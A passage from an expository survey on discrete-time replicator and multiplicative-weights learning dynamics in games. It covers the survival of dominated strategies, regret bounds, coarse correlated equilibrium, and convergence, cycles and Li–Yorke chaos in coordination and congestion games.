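The linear rule's bias towards single actions can still be useful. Viossat gives a three-action game in which the row payoffs are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 1). The third action strictly dominates an equal mix of the other two. Under any rule with a concave ln f, the product x_1 x_2 therefore tends to zero, so the first two actions cannot both stay common in the population.

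### Why continuous time gives a different condition

In continuous time, the corresponding law is dx_i/dt = x_i (f(u_i) − f̄), where f̄ is the average of f(u) over the current mixture. Here f is a growth rate, so the logarithm of x_i/x_j changes at the rate f(u_i) − f(u_j). In discrete time f is a multiplier, so the logarithm changes by ln f(u_i) − ln f(u_j) in each round. The proof by convexity therefore applies to f in continuous time and to ln f in discrete time, because these are the quantities that add up over time.

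The next table compares the two for the original example, with a payoff of 2.3 for M. The opponent spends equal time on L and R, or alternates between them in discrete rounds.

| f(u) | Average growth rate of T and B | Growth rate of M | Factor for T and B, two rounds | Factor for M, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √u | 1.50 | 1.52 | 2 | 2.3 |
| u | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 5.29 |
| u³ | 32.5 | 12.2 | 64 | 148 |
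| exp(u) | 28.7 | 10.0 | 148 | 99 |

In continuous time, M dies out with every function in the table except the square root, the only one that is not convex. In discrete time, M dies out only with the exponential.

In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) showed that all strictly dominated pure strategies die out under continuous-time convex monotonic dynamics, where an action grows more slowly than any mixture that earns more. They also showed that, when growth rates depend only on current payoffs, any violation of this property allows a dominated strategy to survive in some game from a large set of starting points. The replicator equation has this property, with f(u) = u. Because this f is linear, the equation also eliminates dominated mixtures, a result that Viossat credits to Samuelson and Zhang.

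### Small steps

The linear rule approximates the replicator equation when η is small. Cabrales and Sobel (1992) showed in *On the limit points of discrete selection dynamics* that, for any given game, the rule eliminates dominated strategies if the step is small enough. For large C, ln(C + u) is close to ln C + u/C, which is linear in u. The small remaining curvature cannot outweigh a fixed payoff advantage.

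The required C depends on the game, however. In the example, it rises quickly as M's payoff approaches the 2.5 that the mixture earns.

| Payoff of M | C must exceed | η must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 2.4 | 8.8 | 0.11 |
| 2.49 | 110 | 0.009 |

For any fixed η, there is therefore a game in which the linear rule fails. A step size that falls over time avoids this. Viossat proves that a single rule eliminates dominated strategies in every game if C grows without limit and the sum of 1/C over all rounds is infinite. The sum is infinite if C equals the round number, but finite if C equals the square of the round number, in which case play may effectively stop before the dominated strategy has disappeared.

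### A population that creates its own variation

Dekel and Scotchmer's *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) had already described a game in which a single population produces the variation itself, without the seemingly artificial opponent who alternates forever and never learns. The game adds a fourth action, D, to rock-paper-scissors. Among the original three actions, a win pays 2.35, a tie pays 1 and a loss pays 0. D earns 1.1 against each of them and 0 against itself, and each of them earns 0.1 against D.

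An equal mix of the three original actions earns about 1.117 against any of them and 0.1 against D, so it strictly dominates D. Under the replicator equation, the population would spiral in towards this mix and D would disappear. Under the proportional rule that Dekel and Scotchmer used, the population spirals outwards, and near the equal mix its distance from the mix grows by about 13% per round.

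The spiral takes the population towards states where one or two of the original actions make up almost everyone. The average payoff there is at most 1.0875, while D earns 1.1, so D spreads. At every moment one of the original actions earns more than D, but that action is rare and adds little to the average, and by the time it becomes common another action earns more. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that D dies out only if the other three actions start with exactly equal shares.

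Hofbauer and Weibull used a similar game, based on rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, for their continuous-time result. Viossat shows that their construction also works in discrete rounds if ln f replaces f in the condition.

### Dominated strategies and "as if" rationality

Economists often defend the assumption that people are rational by arguing that selection or learning removes irrational behaviour, so people act as if they were rational. *The 'as if' Approach to Game Theory* (Weibull 1994) contrasts this evolutionary argument with the usual justifications of game-theoretic predictions, which assume rational individuals with coordinated expectations. Avoiding strictly dominated strategies is among the weakest requirements of rationality, so a natural test of the argument is whether selection or learning removes them.

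In the T, M, B example, no belief about the opponent would make M the best choice, because T earns more than M's 2.3 if the probability of L is above 0.43, and B does if it is below 0.57. Yet under the proportional rule everyone may end up playing M. The "as if" argument therefore holds for actions that are dominated by another single action, either from the start or after other actions have been eliminated in the same way. For other dominated actions, it depends on f. This is a problem for the biological version, because ln f is concave for a rule that counts offspring in separate generations, and selection is then reliable only if the game has a small enough effect on reproduction.

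Part of the problem is that nobody in these populations plays the dominating mixture. Individuals who inherited the equal mix of T and B would have an expected payoff of 2.5 in every round, so over two rounds the proportional rule would multiply their share by 6.25, against 5.29 for M. Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that if individuals can inherit mixed strategies and all mixed strategies are present at the start, the proportional rule eliminates every strictly dominated strategy, as well as every strategy that becomes dominated after others have gone.

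Whether M is irrational also depends on what the payoffs mean. If they count offspring, their logarithms measure growth, and the logarithms average 0.69 for T and 0.83 for M. M is then the better choice against an alternating opponent for anyone who must play the same pure action in every generation. An economist who treats the original payoffs as utilities would still call M irrational. Dekel and Scotchmer recognised this difficulty. To connect payoffs with utility, they suggested either assuming that people with higher utility have more children who copy them or treating the dynamics as a model of learning.

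They also tested whether more sophisticated players would remove D from their game. Half of the population always plays D, and the other half plays the best reply to the previous round's population. The best repliers all choose the same action, so they tie with each other and earn 1, but they lose to D and earn 0.1. The D players earn 1.1 against the best repliers and 0 against each other, so both groups average 0.55. If the best repliers grow to more than half of the population, D earns more and recovers. Because both groups earn the same, no choice of f would disturb the balance, including the exponential one. The exponential rule's guarantee covers only fixed actions, not rules for choosing actions.

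Random shocks are less of a threat to the argument that dominated strategies die out. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) extends the replicator equation with shocks, such as changes in market demand, that affect everyone who uses a given strategy. If the shocks are below a certain size, which need not be close to zero, dominated strategies still die out with probability one. If there are also rare mutations, dominated strategies remain in the population but are unlikely to be common after a long time.

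Changing how people find new strategies can matter more. Hofbauer and Sandholm's *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (2011) proves that even an action dominated by a single other action can survive under a large class of dynamics in which unused actions can return, including the Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Mertikopoulos and Viossat's *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) explains this survival by an advantage for rare strategies and shows that imitation can create the same advantage.

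Suppose each person observes three others, lists the different strategies they use, and considers one from the list at random. If there are two strategies and 10% of people use one of them, that one is considered 13.6% of the time. If both strategies always earn the same and people copy successful ones without comparing them with their own, each strategy's share moves towards one half. If one strategy earns slightly less, the shares still settle near one half, so the dominated strategy survives. Under a discrete replicator rule, two actions that earn the same keep the same ratio however rare one of them is, so rarity gives a dominated action no advantage to offset its lower payoff.

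## Regret and what average play converges to

Against an alternating opponent in the T, M, B example, the proportional rule settles on M and earns 0.2 less per round than it would by always playing T. This gap is its regret per round, measured against the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret rule's regret per round tends to zero whatever the other players do.

Regret takes the opponents' moves as fixed, so it ignores how they would have reacted to a different strategy. For example, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat has zero regret. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects forever, and defecting was the best action against each of those moves. Yet always cooperating would have earned 2 a round instead of 1, because tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating.

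### A bound for the exponential rule

Each of n actions starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied every round by exp(ηu_i), where u_i is the action's payoff in that round. The probability of playing an action is its weight divided by the total weight W, which starts at n. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and U_i is the total payoff of action i over T rounds. The proof bounds the growth of ln W from above and below.

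The lower limit comes from the best action. Its final weight is exp(ηU_best), and W cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so

final ln W − ln n ≥ ηU_best − ln n

For the upper limit, note that W grows in each round by the factor Σ x_i exp(ηu_i). If every action earned ū, the logarithm of this factor would be ηū. Differences between payoffs add to it, but by Hoeffding's lemma they add at most η²/8:

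ln Σ x_i exp(ηu_i) ≤ ηū + η²/8

*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) contains a full proof of the lemma. Let ψ(s) be the logarithm of Σ x_i exp(s(u_i − ū)). At s = 0, both ψ and its slope are zero. The second derivative of ψ is the variance of the payoffs under the probabilities that an exponential step of size s would produce. Payoffs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so integrating twice from 0 to η gives ψ(η) ≤ η²/8.

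Summing over T rounds, ln W grows by at most η times the learner's total payoff plus η²T/8. Combining the two limits and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ ln n / η + ηT/8

The proof doesn't depend on where the payoffs come from, so the bound holds against any opponent. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) uses the same argument with unequal starting probabilities and a payoff range of c, which replaces ln n with ln(1/x_i(0)) and multiplies the ηT/8 term by c².

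The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √(T ln n / 2). The table shows the case of two actions and 1,000 rounds.

| η | ln n / η | ηT/8 | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.3 | 1.3 | 70.6 |
| 0.074 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 |

A small step makes the learner slow to find the better action, while a large step makes it overreact to each round. With the best step size, the learner loses less than 0.02 per round. The number of actions has little effect on the bound on total regret, which rises only to 83 with a million actions.

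No learner can do much better than the regret bound in the worst case. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides which of two actions has a payoff of 1 and which has a payoff of 0. Over 1,000 rounds, any learner earns 500 on average, while the action with the higher total earns about 512.6 on average. The expected regret is therefore about 12.6, compared with the bound of 18.6. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) gives √T as the standard worst-case rate.

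A learner can also actually incur the ηT/8 term. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0 in odd rounds and 0 and 1 in even rounds. An exponential learner who starts at one half earns 0.5 in each odd round, shifts towards the action that just earned 1, and then earns about η/4 less than 0.5 in the even round. Either fixed action averages 0.5, so regret grows by about η/8 per round for as long as play lasts, and the exponential rule with a fixed step is not strictly no-regret.

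Under the continuous-time replicator equation, ln x_i changes at the rate u_i − ū, so regret against action i equals ln(x_i(T)/x_i(0)). If play starts with equal weight on all n actions, this is at most ln n however long the game lasts. Sorin describes discrete-time regret bounds as the sum of this continuous-time part and an error from approximating continuous time with discrete rounds.

These results concern the learner's expected payoff. If a player draws one action per round, the total payoff varies by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 16 over 1,000 rounds. Divided by the number of rounds, this variation also tends to zero as play continues.

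### Steps for an unknown number of rounds

The best η depends on T. A learner who does not know T can use the "doubling trick", restarting the rule after 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, each time with the best η for the next block. This raises the bound only by a constant factor. The learner can also use a step that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a worst-case bound of √(T ln n) for Hedge, or 26.3 in the example above. If payoffs are independent draws from fixed distributions and the best action leads by Δ on average, it also gives a bound of (4 ln n + 25)/Δ, which does not grow with T.

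The shrinking step has to multiply the whole payoff total. Suppose action A has payoff 1 and B has payoff 0 for 250 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. If a learner applies the step 1/√t only to the payoffs of round t, later rounds count for less, and A keeps its lead until about round 956. After 950 rounds, B's total payoff is 700 and the learner's is about 270, so regret is about 430. A learner who multiplies the whole total by 1/√t switches around round 500, and its regret after 950 rounds is less than 5.

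That second learner uses follow-the-regularised-leader with a changing step, which is not a discrete replicator rule. The doubling trick is closer to one, because the learner uses the plain exponential rule within each block.

### The linear rule and the size of payoffs

Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, apply the total-weight argument to the linear rule, which they call "prod". Here W grows by exactly 1 + ηū in each round, and ln(1 + ηū) is at most ηū, so the upper limit needs no correction. The correction moves to the lower limit. Action k ends with a weight equal to the product of its multipliers 1 + ηu_k, and the logarithm of this product can fall short of ηU_k. The shortfall is small because

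ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z ≥ −1/2

The difference between the two sides is zero at z = 0 and has the slope z(1 + 2z)/(1 + z), which is negative just below zero and positive above it, so zero is the minimum. If no payoff is below −M and η is at most 1/(2M), then

regret against action k ≤ ln n / η + ηQ_k

where Q_k is the sum of the squares of action k's payoffs. The best η gives 2√(Q_k ln n), provided it respects the limit of 1/(2M).

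When payoffs are always close to 1 in size, this guarantee is worse than the exponential rule's. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, Q_k is 1,000 and the bound is 52.7. If action k always earns 0.1 or −0.1, Q_k is 10 and the bound falls to 5.3. Changing one of these payoffs to 1 would raise the bound only to 5.5, but it would raise the basic exponential bound from 3.7 to 20.5, because that bound depends on the full range of payoffs.

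The squared payoffs in Q_k also depend on where zero is set. Suppose the best action has a loss of 1 in ten of the 1,000 rounds and a loss of 0 in the rest. If losses are written as negative payoffs, Q_k is 10. If payoffs are written as 1 minus the loss, Q_k is 990 and the bound is about ten times as high. A linear learner therefore does best when payoffs are written so that good actions earn close to zero.

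The exponential rule can also adapt. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a regret bound for it when the step size changes over time. The bound's main term depends on the variance of payoffs under the learner's probabilities. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change this variance.

*A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) removes the dependence on zero in another way. It applies the linear rule to the gap between each action's payoff and the learner's, and gives each action its own step size. With one common step size, the update is pairwise proportional imitation, x_i[1 + η(u_i − ū)], which lies outside the discrete replicator family. Its total weight stays constant because the gaps average to zero, and the argument above bounds the regret by ln n / η plus η times the sum of squared gaps. A rule can therefore have low regret without belonging to the family.

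### Regret under other reweighting functions

Every discrete replicator rule is the exponential rule applied to ln f(u), so the proof applies to any f, but only for regret measured in ln f(u). A learner can have low regret by that measure and still do badly in payoffs.

The proportional rule does this in the T, M, B example, where M has the highest average ln u but not the highest average payoff. When the rule starts from equal probabilities, its regret is about 202 after 1,000 rounds and about 2,002 after 10,000. An exponential learner with the best step size has regret of at most about 70 after 1,000 rounds and about 222 after 10,000.

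A smaller step repairs this if it shrinks the payoffs before f acts on them. Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short interval, so if f is smooth and rising at zero,

ln f(ηu) = constant + aηu + an error of order η²

for some positive a. Dividing by aη leaves an error of order η per round, the same order as the exponential rule's own η/8. With η proportional to 1/√T, regret then grows only like √T. Adding background fitness to the proportional rule works this way.

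Raising f to a small power does not help, because it leaves the curvature of ln f relative to its slope unchanged. With f(u) = u^0.1, M still takes over, but more slowly, and regret still approaches 0.2 per round.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player can gain by committing in advance to a fixed action while the others keep to the distribution. If all players are no-regret, the distribution of their joint play, meaning how often each combination has occurred over T rounds, approaches the set of these equilibria. A player's regret per round is the average payoff the best fixed action would have earned against the others' recorded play, minus the player's actual average payoff. If every player's regret per round is at most ε, no player could gain more than ε by committing to one action.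 With two actions per player, the exponential rule's bound guarantees ε = 0.01 after about 3,500 rounds.

The players' actions can be correlated over time even though the players do not coordinate. If two players in the hawk–dove game alternate between hawk against dove and dove against hawk, each earns an average of 1 per round. Always playing hawk or always playing dove against the same sequence of opponent actions would earn 0.5, so the alternating play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, where both independently play hawk half the time, each earns 0.5.

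Every Nash equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann, no player can gain by deviating, even after learning which action the distribution assigns them. Sorin uses rock-paper-scissors to give an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. The players always tie, on rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each. No fixed action does better, because each wins, loses and ties equally often against the opponent. But a player who learns that they are assigned rock knows that the opponent will also play rock, and gains by switching to paper.

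Reaching correlated equilibrium requires a stronger learner, one with no regret about not having switched from any action to another in only the rounds where it played that action. Such a learner can run one copy of a no-regret rule for each action and scale the payoffs each copy receives by the probability of playing its action. It then plays a mixture that stays the same when each action is replaced by a draw from its copy's mixture.

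### Two-player zero-sum games

Here average play has a much sharper limit. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' time-averaged strategies, u(x, y) player 1's payoff and v player 1's average payoff per round. Player 2 earns the negative of what player 1 earns. Then

player 1's regret per round = max over k of u(k, ȳ) − v

player 2's regret per round = v − min over l of u(x̄, l)

Adding the two cancels v and leaves the gap between the most that player 1 could earn against ȳ and the least that player 2 could hold player 1 to against x̄. This gap is zero exactly when (x̄, ȳ) is a Nash equilibrium. It is at most 0.037 if both players use the exponential rule with two actions, payoffs in a range of 1, and the best step size for 1,000 rounds.

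With more players or payoffs that do not sum to zero, v does not cancel, and small regret no longer implies that the averages are close to a Nash equilibrium. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, add that computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that the problem is intractable.

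### Faster rates when everyone learns

The √T rate allows for an opponent who produces arbitrary payoffs. When all players learn gradually, payoffs change slowly from round to round, and a learner can exploit this by counting the latest round twice, as in optimistic multiplicative weights. In August 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* settled a long-standing question by proving that regret in such self-play can stay below a constant forever in every finite game. For N players with n actions each, the constant was 2¹¹² × N²¹ times a power of ln n. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, independently reached a constant of order N³(ln n)².

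Soleymani and Piliouras then reduced the regret bound to 96√N(2 + ln n), which is about 366 for two players with two actions each. The plain exponential rule's bound stays below that for about the first 386,000 rounds. Both are upper bounds, so actual regret may be far lower.

Ordinary optimistic multiplicative weights with a fixed step also has constant regret, according to *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026). But Ha and Luo report that with three or more players, the constant can grow exponentially with the number of players times the number of actions. They fix this by shrinking each player's step as regret moves away from zero in either direction, even when the player is doing unusually well. This brings the constant back to order √N ln n while keeping the √T guarantee against hostile opponents.

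### Averages and best replies

In two-player games, an exponential learner's strategy after T rounds is the softmax of ηT times each action's payoff against the opponent's average strategy. As T grows, this approaches a best reply to that average, so the learner's own average strategy moves approximately toward a best reply too. With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, an action whose payoff against the opponent's average is 0.05 below the best action's has less than 1% of the best action's probability.

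In round T, the learner's average moves a fraction 1/T of the way towards its current strategy, which is nearly a best reply to the opponent's average play. The two players' averages therefore approximately follow the best-reply dynamics, in which each strategy moves towards a best reply to the other, but they move more slowly over time. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat proved this for the replicator equation in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics* (2009). Every limit point of the averages lies in the set that attracts all paths of the best-reply dynamics. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm extended the result to learners that use penalties other than entropy.

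In zero-sum games, the best-reply dynamics lead to Nash equilibrium. This strengthens the regret argument, which only guarantees a long-run gap of at most η/4 for two exponential learners with a fixed η. Because the softmax formula also holds in discrete rounds, the learners' average play can close the gap completely. In a three-action game that Lloyd Shapley constructed in the 1960s, best replies cycle forever, and the averages need not settle either.

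Playing an exact best reply to the opponent's average past play, as in fictitious play, does not guarantee low regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give an example with two actions, L and R. The players earn 1 and √2 if both choose L, √2 and 1 if both choose R, and nothing otherwise. If they start with different actions, they always switch at the same time and never match. Each earns zero forever, while one of the fixed actions would have earned at least 0.58 a round. Fictitious play has no regret in continuous time, because an action remains a best reply for as long as the player uses it. In discrete time, the action may stop being a best reply before the round ends.

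### What no regret leaves open

The set of coarse correlated equilibria is often large. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that it can even contain play that uses only strictly dominated actions. For example, take a coordination game in which players earn 1 for matching on A or on B and 0 for a mismatch. Add a copy of each action, A′ and B′, that matches in the same way but always pays 0.1 less, so that A′ and B′ are strictly dominated. Suppose the players alternate together between both playing A′ and both playing B′. Each earns 0.9 a round, while the best fixed action, such as A, would average 0.5 against the same opponent, so both players have negative regret.

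Two exponential learners cannot end up at an outcome that uses strictly dominated strategies, because their rule eliminates all such strategies. This follows from the form of the rule, not from no-regret alone. The replicator equation also need not lead to correlated equilibrium, despite its low regret. Sorin cites a game by Viossat whose only correlated equilibrium is pure, and the weight the equation puts on that equilibrium goes to zero.

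Dynamics are uncoupled if each player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoff functions, which is true of every discrete replicator rule. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled dynamics of the smooth continuous-time kind they study can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, even when the equilibrium is unique.

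Matching pennies illustrates the obstacle. Player 1's equilibrium mixture makes player 2 indifferent, so it depends on player 2's payoffs. Changing those payoffs slightly moves player 1's equilibrium mixture but not player 2's. Player 1's rule cannot respond to the change, so if it is to rest at equilibrium in every such game, it must leave player 1 at any of these mixtures whenever player 2 plays the equilibrium one. The same holds for player 2, so neither player's rule returns its mixture to equilibrium on its own. Each mixture can be corrected only through the other player's reaction, which tends to move the pair around the equilibrium.

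The survey *Regret, equilibrium, and learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, 2026) covers both the convergence of averages in zero-sum games and a "folk theorem" that links Nash equilibria to the points that attract the players' current strategies. In *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) write that far less is known about current strategies than about averages. They cite a series of results showing that only strict Nash equilibria are stable and attracting under regularised learning, the class that includes the exponential rule. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, so the current strategies have no equilibrium to settle at, even though their averages converge to one.

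## Convergence and chaos in coordination and congestion games

The choice of reweighting function f does not always affect where play ends up. It has no effect in the population from the first section that mixes tit-for-tat with constant defection. If a share x plays tit-for-tat in that ten-round match, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 11x and defection earns 10 + 2x, so each round multiplies the odds of tit-for-tat by

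f(9 + 11x) / f(10 + 2x)

Since f is increasing, this factor is above 1 exactly when x is above 1/9. A share that starts above 1/9 keeps rising until everyone plays tit-for-tat, while one that starts below 1/9 falls until everyone defects. The threshold is 1/9 for every increasing f and every step size η.

The basin of attraction of a state is the set of starting points from which play converges to it. Here f changes only how fast play moves within each basin. Under the exponential rule, a tit-for-tat share that starts at 12% passes one half in five rounds with η = 1 and in about 30 rounds with η = 0.1.

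### Basins with two separate players

The basins are harder to find when two separate players learn, one playing tit-for-tat with probability p and the other with probability q. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of p change at the rate 9q − 1 and those of q at the rate 9p − 1, so the ratio of p(1 − p)⁸ to q(1 − q)⁸ stays constant. The boundary between the basins is the curve on which this ratio is 1 and p and q lie on opposite sides of 1/9. A cooperative start by one player can make up for an uncooperative start by the other. If one starts at q = 0.30, the other needs only p = 0.0204 for both to end up playing tit-for-tat.

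The step size now affects the outcome. From p = 0.02 and q = 0.30, the replicator equation leads to mutual defection. The exponential rule with η = 1 instead moves p and q to 0.100 and 0.159, then both to 0.146. This is above 1/9, so the players end up at tit-for-tat.

With more than two actions, no simple formula describes the boundary. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test that can confirm that a starting point lies in the basin of a chosen strict equilibrium. For each player, the test uses the smallest log-ratio between the equilibrium action and any alternative, and the slowest rate at which this ratio could grow given the other player's smallest ratio. These worst-case rates define a two-variable system with a conserved quantity like the one above. If a related quantity is positive, convergence is guaranteed,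 but a negative value is inconclusive unless each player has only two actions.

Hirota's example adds a fourth action, "coordinate", to rock-paper-scissors. Each player earns 2 if both coordinate and nothing if only one does. The row player starts by coordinating with probability 0.10 and the column player with probability 0.96. At first, coordinating is the column player's worst action, so its probability falls. The test nevertheless proves that both players end up coordinating.

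The test becomes less useful as the number of actions grows. Hirota generated 100 random games of each size and 2,000 starting points per game.

| Actions per player | Starts that converged to the chosen equilibrium | Starts that the test certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.7% |

Every path that converges to the equilibrium eventually enters the certified region. With four to six actions, the typical path entered it in about 40% of the time it took to reach a simpler safe region, where both players' ratios are certain to grow. The test also works for the exponential rule if the step is small enough. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the proof requires η to be below about 0.06.

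### When a mixed equilibrium is stable

Congestion games reward players for avoiding each other, as when drivers choose between two roads. In the simplest version, two people who choose the same action earn nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns γ_A and the one who chose B earns γ_B. In a single population where a share x plays A, A earns γ_A(1 − x) and B earns γ_B x. The payoffs are equal at

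p = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), where both actions earn u* = γ_A γ_B / (γ_A + γ_B)

The replicator equation moves every mixed population to p. To see what a discrete rule does nearby, suppose that x = p + ε, with ε small. A now earns u* − γ_A ε and B earns u* + γ_B ε. The change in ln f between the two is −(γ_A + γ_B) ε f′(u*)/f(u*), where f′ is the slope of f, and this is how much the log-odds of A change. A small change in log-odds changes the share by p(1 − p) times as much, and p(1 − p)(γ_A + γ_B) equals u*. The new distance from equilibrium is therefore

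new ε = ε × [1 − u* f′(u*)/f(u*)]

The distance shrinks if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. Since f is increasing, the equilibrium is locally stable when the elasticity of f, u* f′(u*)/f(u*), is below 2. The elasticity is the percentage by which the multiplier rises when the payoff rises by 1%. The population overshoots the equilibrium when the elasticity is above 1, and the overshoot is larger than the original error when it is above 2.

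| f(u) | Elasticity at u* | Factor on the distance ε | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ηu | ηu*/(1 + ηu*) | 1/(1 + ηu*) | Always |
| u | 1 | 0 | Always |
| u³ | 3 | −2 | Never |
| exp(ηu) | ηu* | 1 − ηu* | If ηu* is below 2 |

The linear rule always passes and never overshoots, because its elasticity stays below 1. The proportional rule reaches p in one round from any mixed start. Under f(u) = u³, the log-odds distance from p doubles and changes sign every round, so the population swings between nearly all A and nearly all B.

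Suppose that γ_A = γ_B = 1, so that p and u* are both one half, and that η = 6. If 40% play A, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4. After one round, the share of A is 0.474 under the linear rule and 0.689 under the exponential rule. Over the next two rounds, the share moves to 0.494 and 0.498 under the linear rule, and to 0.187 and 0.908 under the exponential rule, where it then settles into a cycle between 0.071 and 0.929. The share averages one half over the cycle, the same as at the equilibrium, but the average payoff is 0.13, compared with 0.5 at the equilibrium.

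Adding a constant to every payoff changes these formulas, as it generally changes the linear rule, but the exponential rule responds only to payoff differences. In the hawk–dove game, hawk earns 1 − 2x more than dove, the same difference as between A and B here, so an exponential population playing hawk–dove also starts to cycle once η exceeds 4.

### From cycles to chaos

Local stability describes only what happens from starting points near the equilibrium. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos analyzed every mixed starting point in this congestion game under the linear rule, the exponential rule and pairwise proportional imitation, which lies just outside the family. They scale payoffs so that γ_A + γ_B = 1, which makes u* equal to p(1 − p). For other payoffs, their η corresponds to η(γ_A + γ_B) here.

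Under the linear rule, play converges to p from every mixed start at every step size. The proof rests on the slope of the function that takes x to the next x. The sign of this slope is the sign of

1 + ηp(1 − p) + η(x − p)²

which is always positive. A larger share of A this round therefore always means a larger share next round. A population that starts below p can never land above it, and the share rises steadily towards p. The same holds in reverse from above.

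Near the equilibrium, pairwise imitation and the exponential rule both multiply small deviations by 1 − ηp(1 − p) at each step, so the equilibrium becomes unstable when η exceeds 2/(p(1 − p)). Below that threshold, both rules converge to it from every mixed starting point. Above it, their behavior depends on p.

Imitation can produce invalid shares if η exceeds the smaller of 4/p² and 4/(1 − p)². If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, η reaches this limit before the equilibrium becomes unstable, so imitation converges at every permitted η. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, large permitted values of η make the equilibrium repel nearby states, and play fails to converge from all but countably many starting points. If p is between about 0.444 and 0.556, imitation becomes chaotic when η is close to the limit.

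The exponential rule has no upper limit on η, and it becomes chaotic once η is large enough unless p is exactly one half. In that symmetric game, almost every start leads instead to a cycle between two mirror-image states. Imitation can be chaotic even there.

For p = 0.45, the instability threshold is 2/(0.45 × 0.55), or about 8.1. A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives it as 22/9. The next changes come much sooner under imitation.

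| Change in long-run play, p = 0.45 | Imitation | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium becomes unstable | η = 8.1 | η = 8.1 |
| Two-state cycle gives way to a longer one | about 10.5 | about 25 |
| Three-state cycle visible | about 12.5 | about 55.5 |
| Largest permitted step | 13.2 | None |

Chaos here means Li–Yorke chaos, named after Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, who wrote *Period Three Implies Chaos* (1975). A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and later move apart again, infinitely often. Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous function from an interval to itself has a cycle of three states, it is chaotic and has cycles of every length.

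The proof for the exponential rule shows why large steps produce such cycles. Each round adds η(p − x) to the log-odds of A, so after three rounds the share is below its starting value if the shares in those three rounds add up to more than 3p. If p is below one half and the starting share is between 3p − 1 and p, A is less common than at equilibrium. A very large η then sends nearly everyone to A, and the first two shares alone add up to more than 3p. The share therefore rises after one round but is below its starting value after three. By a later theorem of Li, Misiurewicz, Pianigiani and Yorke, this pattern guarantees a three-state cycle.

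For example, with p = 0.4 and η = 40, a share that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.959, then to almost exactly 0, then to 0.039. The first three shares add up to 1.259, which is more than 3p = 1.2.

For payoffs of at most 1, these thresholds are larger than the step sizes that give low regret, such as 0.074 for two actions and 1,000 rounds. Scaling up payoffs has the same effect as scaling up η, so the thresholds fall as payoffs grow. If each of 1,000 drivers adds one unit to the cost of a road, payoffs are 1,000 times as large and the threshold of 8.1 falls to 0.0081.

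### Two learners instead of a population

Palaiopanos and colleagues had earlier found cycles and chaos in the two-player game. Each player chooses one of two roads, and the cost of a road is half the number of players using it. They gave both players the same starting probability and the same exponential rule, which has η = 10 in the notation used here. By symmetry the two strategies stay equal, so one number describes both. Almost every shared starting probability leads to a cycle between two states. When the second road's cost per user is 40% higher and η is larger, the same construction gives a cycle of three states, which implies chaos.

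This result depends on the players starting with equal probabilities. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of taking the first road. Each round adds 5(1 − 2y) to the first player's log-odds and 5(1 − 2x) to the second's, so the first player's log-odds minus the second's changes by 10(x − y). This change has the same sign as the existing difference, so any initial difference grows. Players who start at 0.40 and 0.41 reach 0.26 and 0.36 after two rounds, 0.04 and 0.72 after four, and 0.004 and 0.996 after five. They then almost always take different roads, which is a strict equilibrium.

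A single population has no second player to differ from, and small differences in x do not break the cycle. Cycles and chaos are therefore a more robust prediction for a large population than for two individuals. The same distinction appears in the hawk–dove game of the first section, where two separate learners leave the mixed equilibrium unless they start exactly alike.

### Statistics of chaotic play

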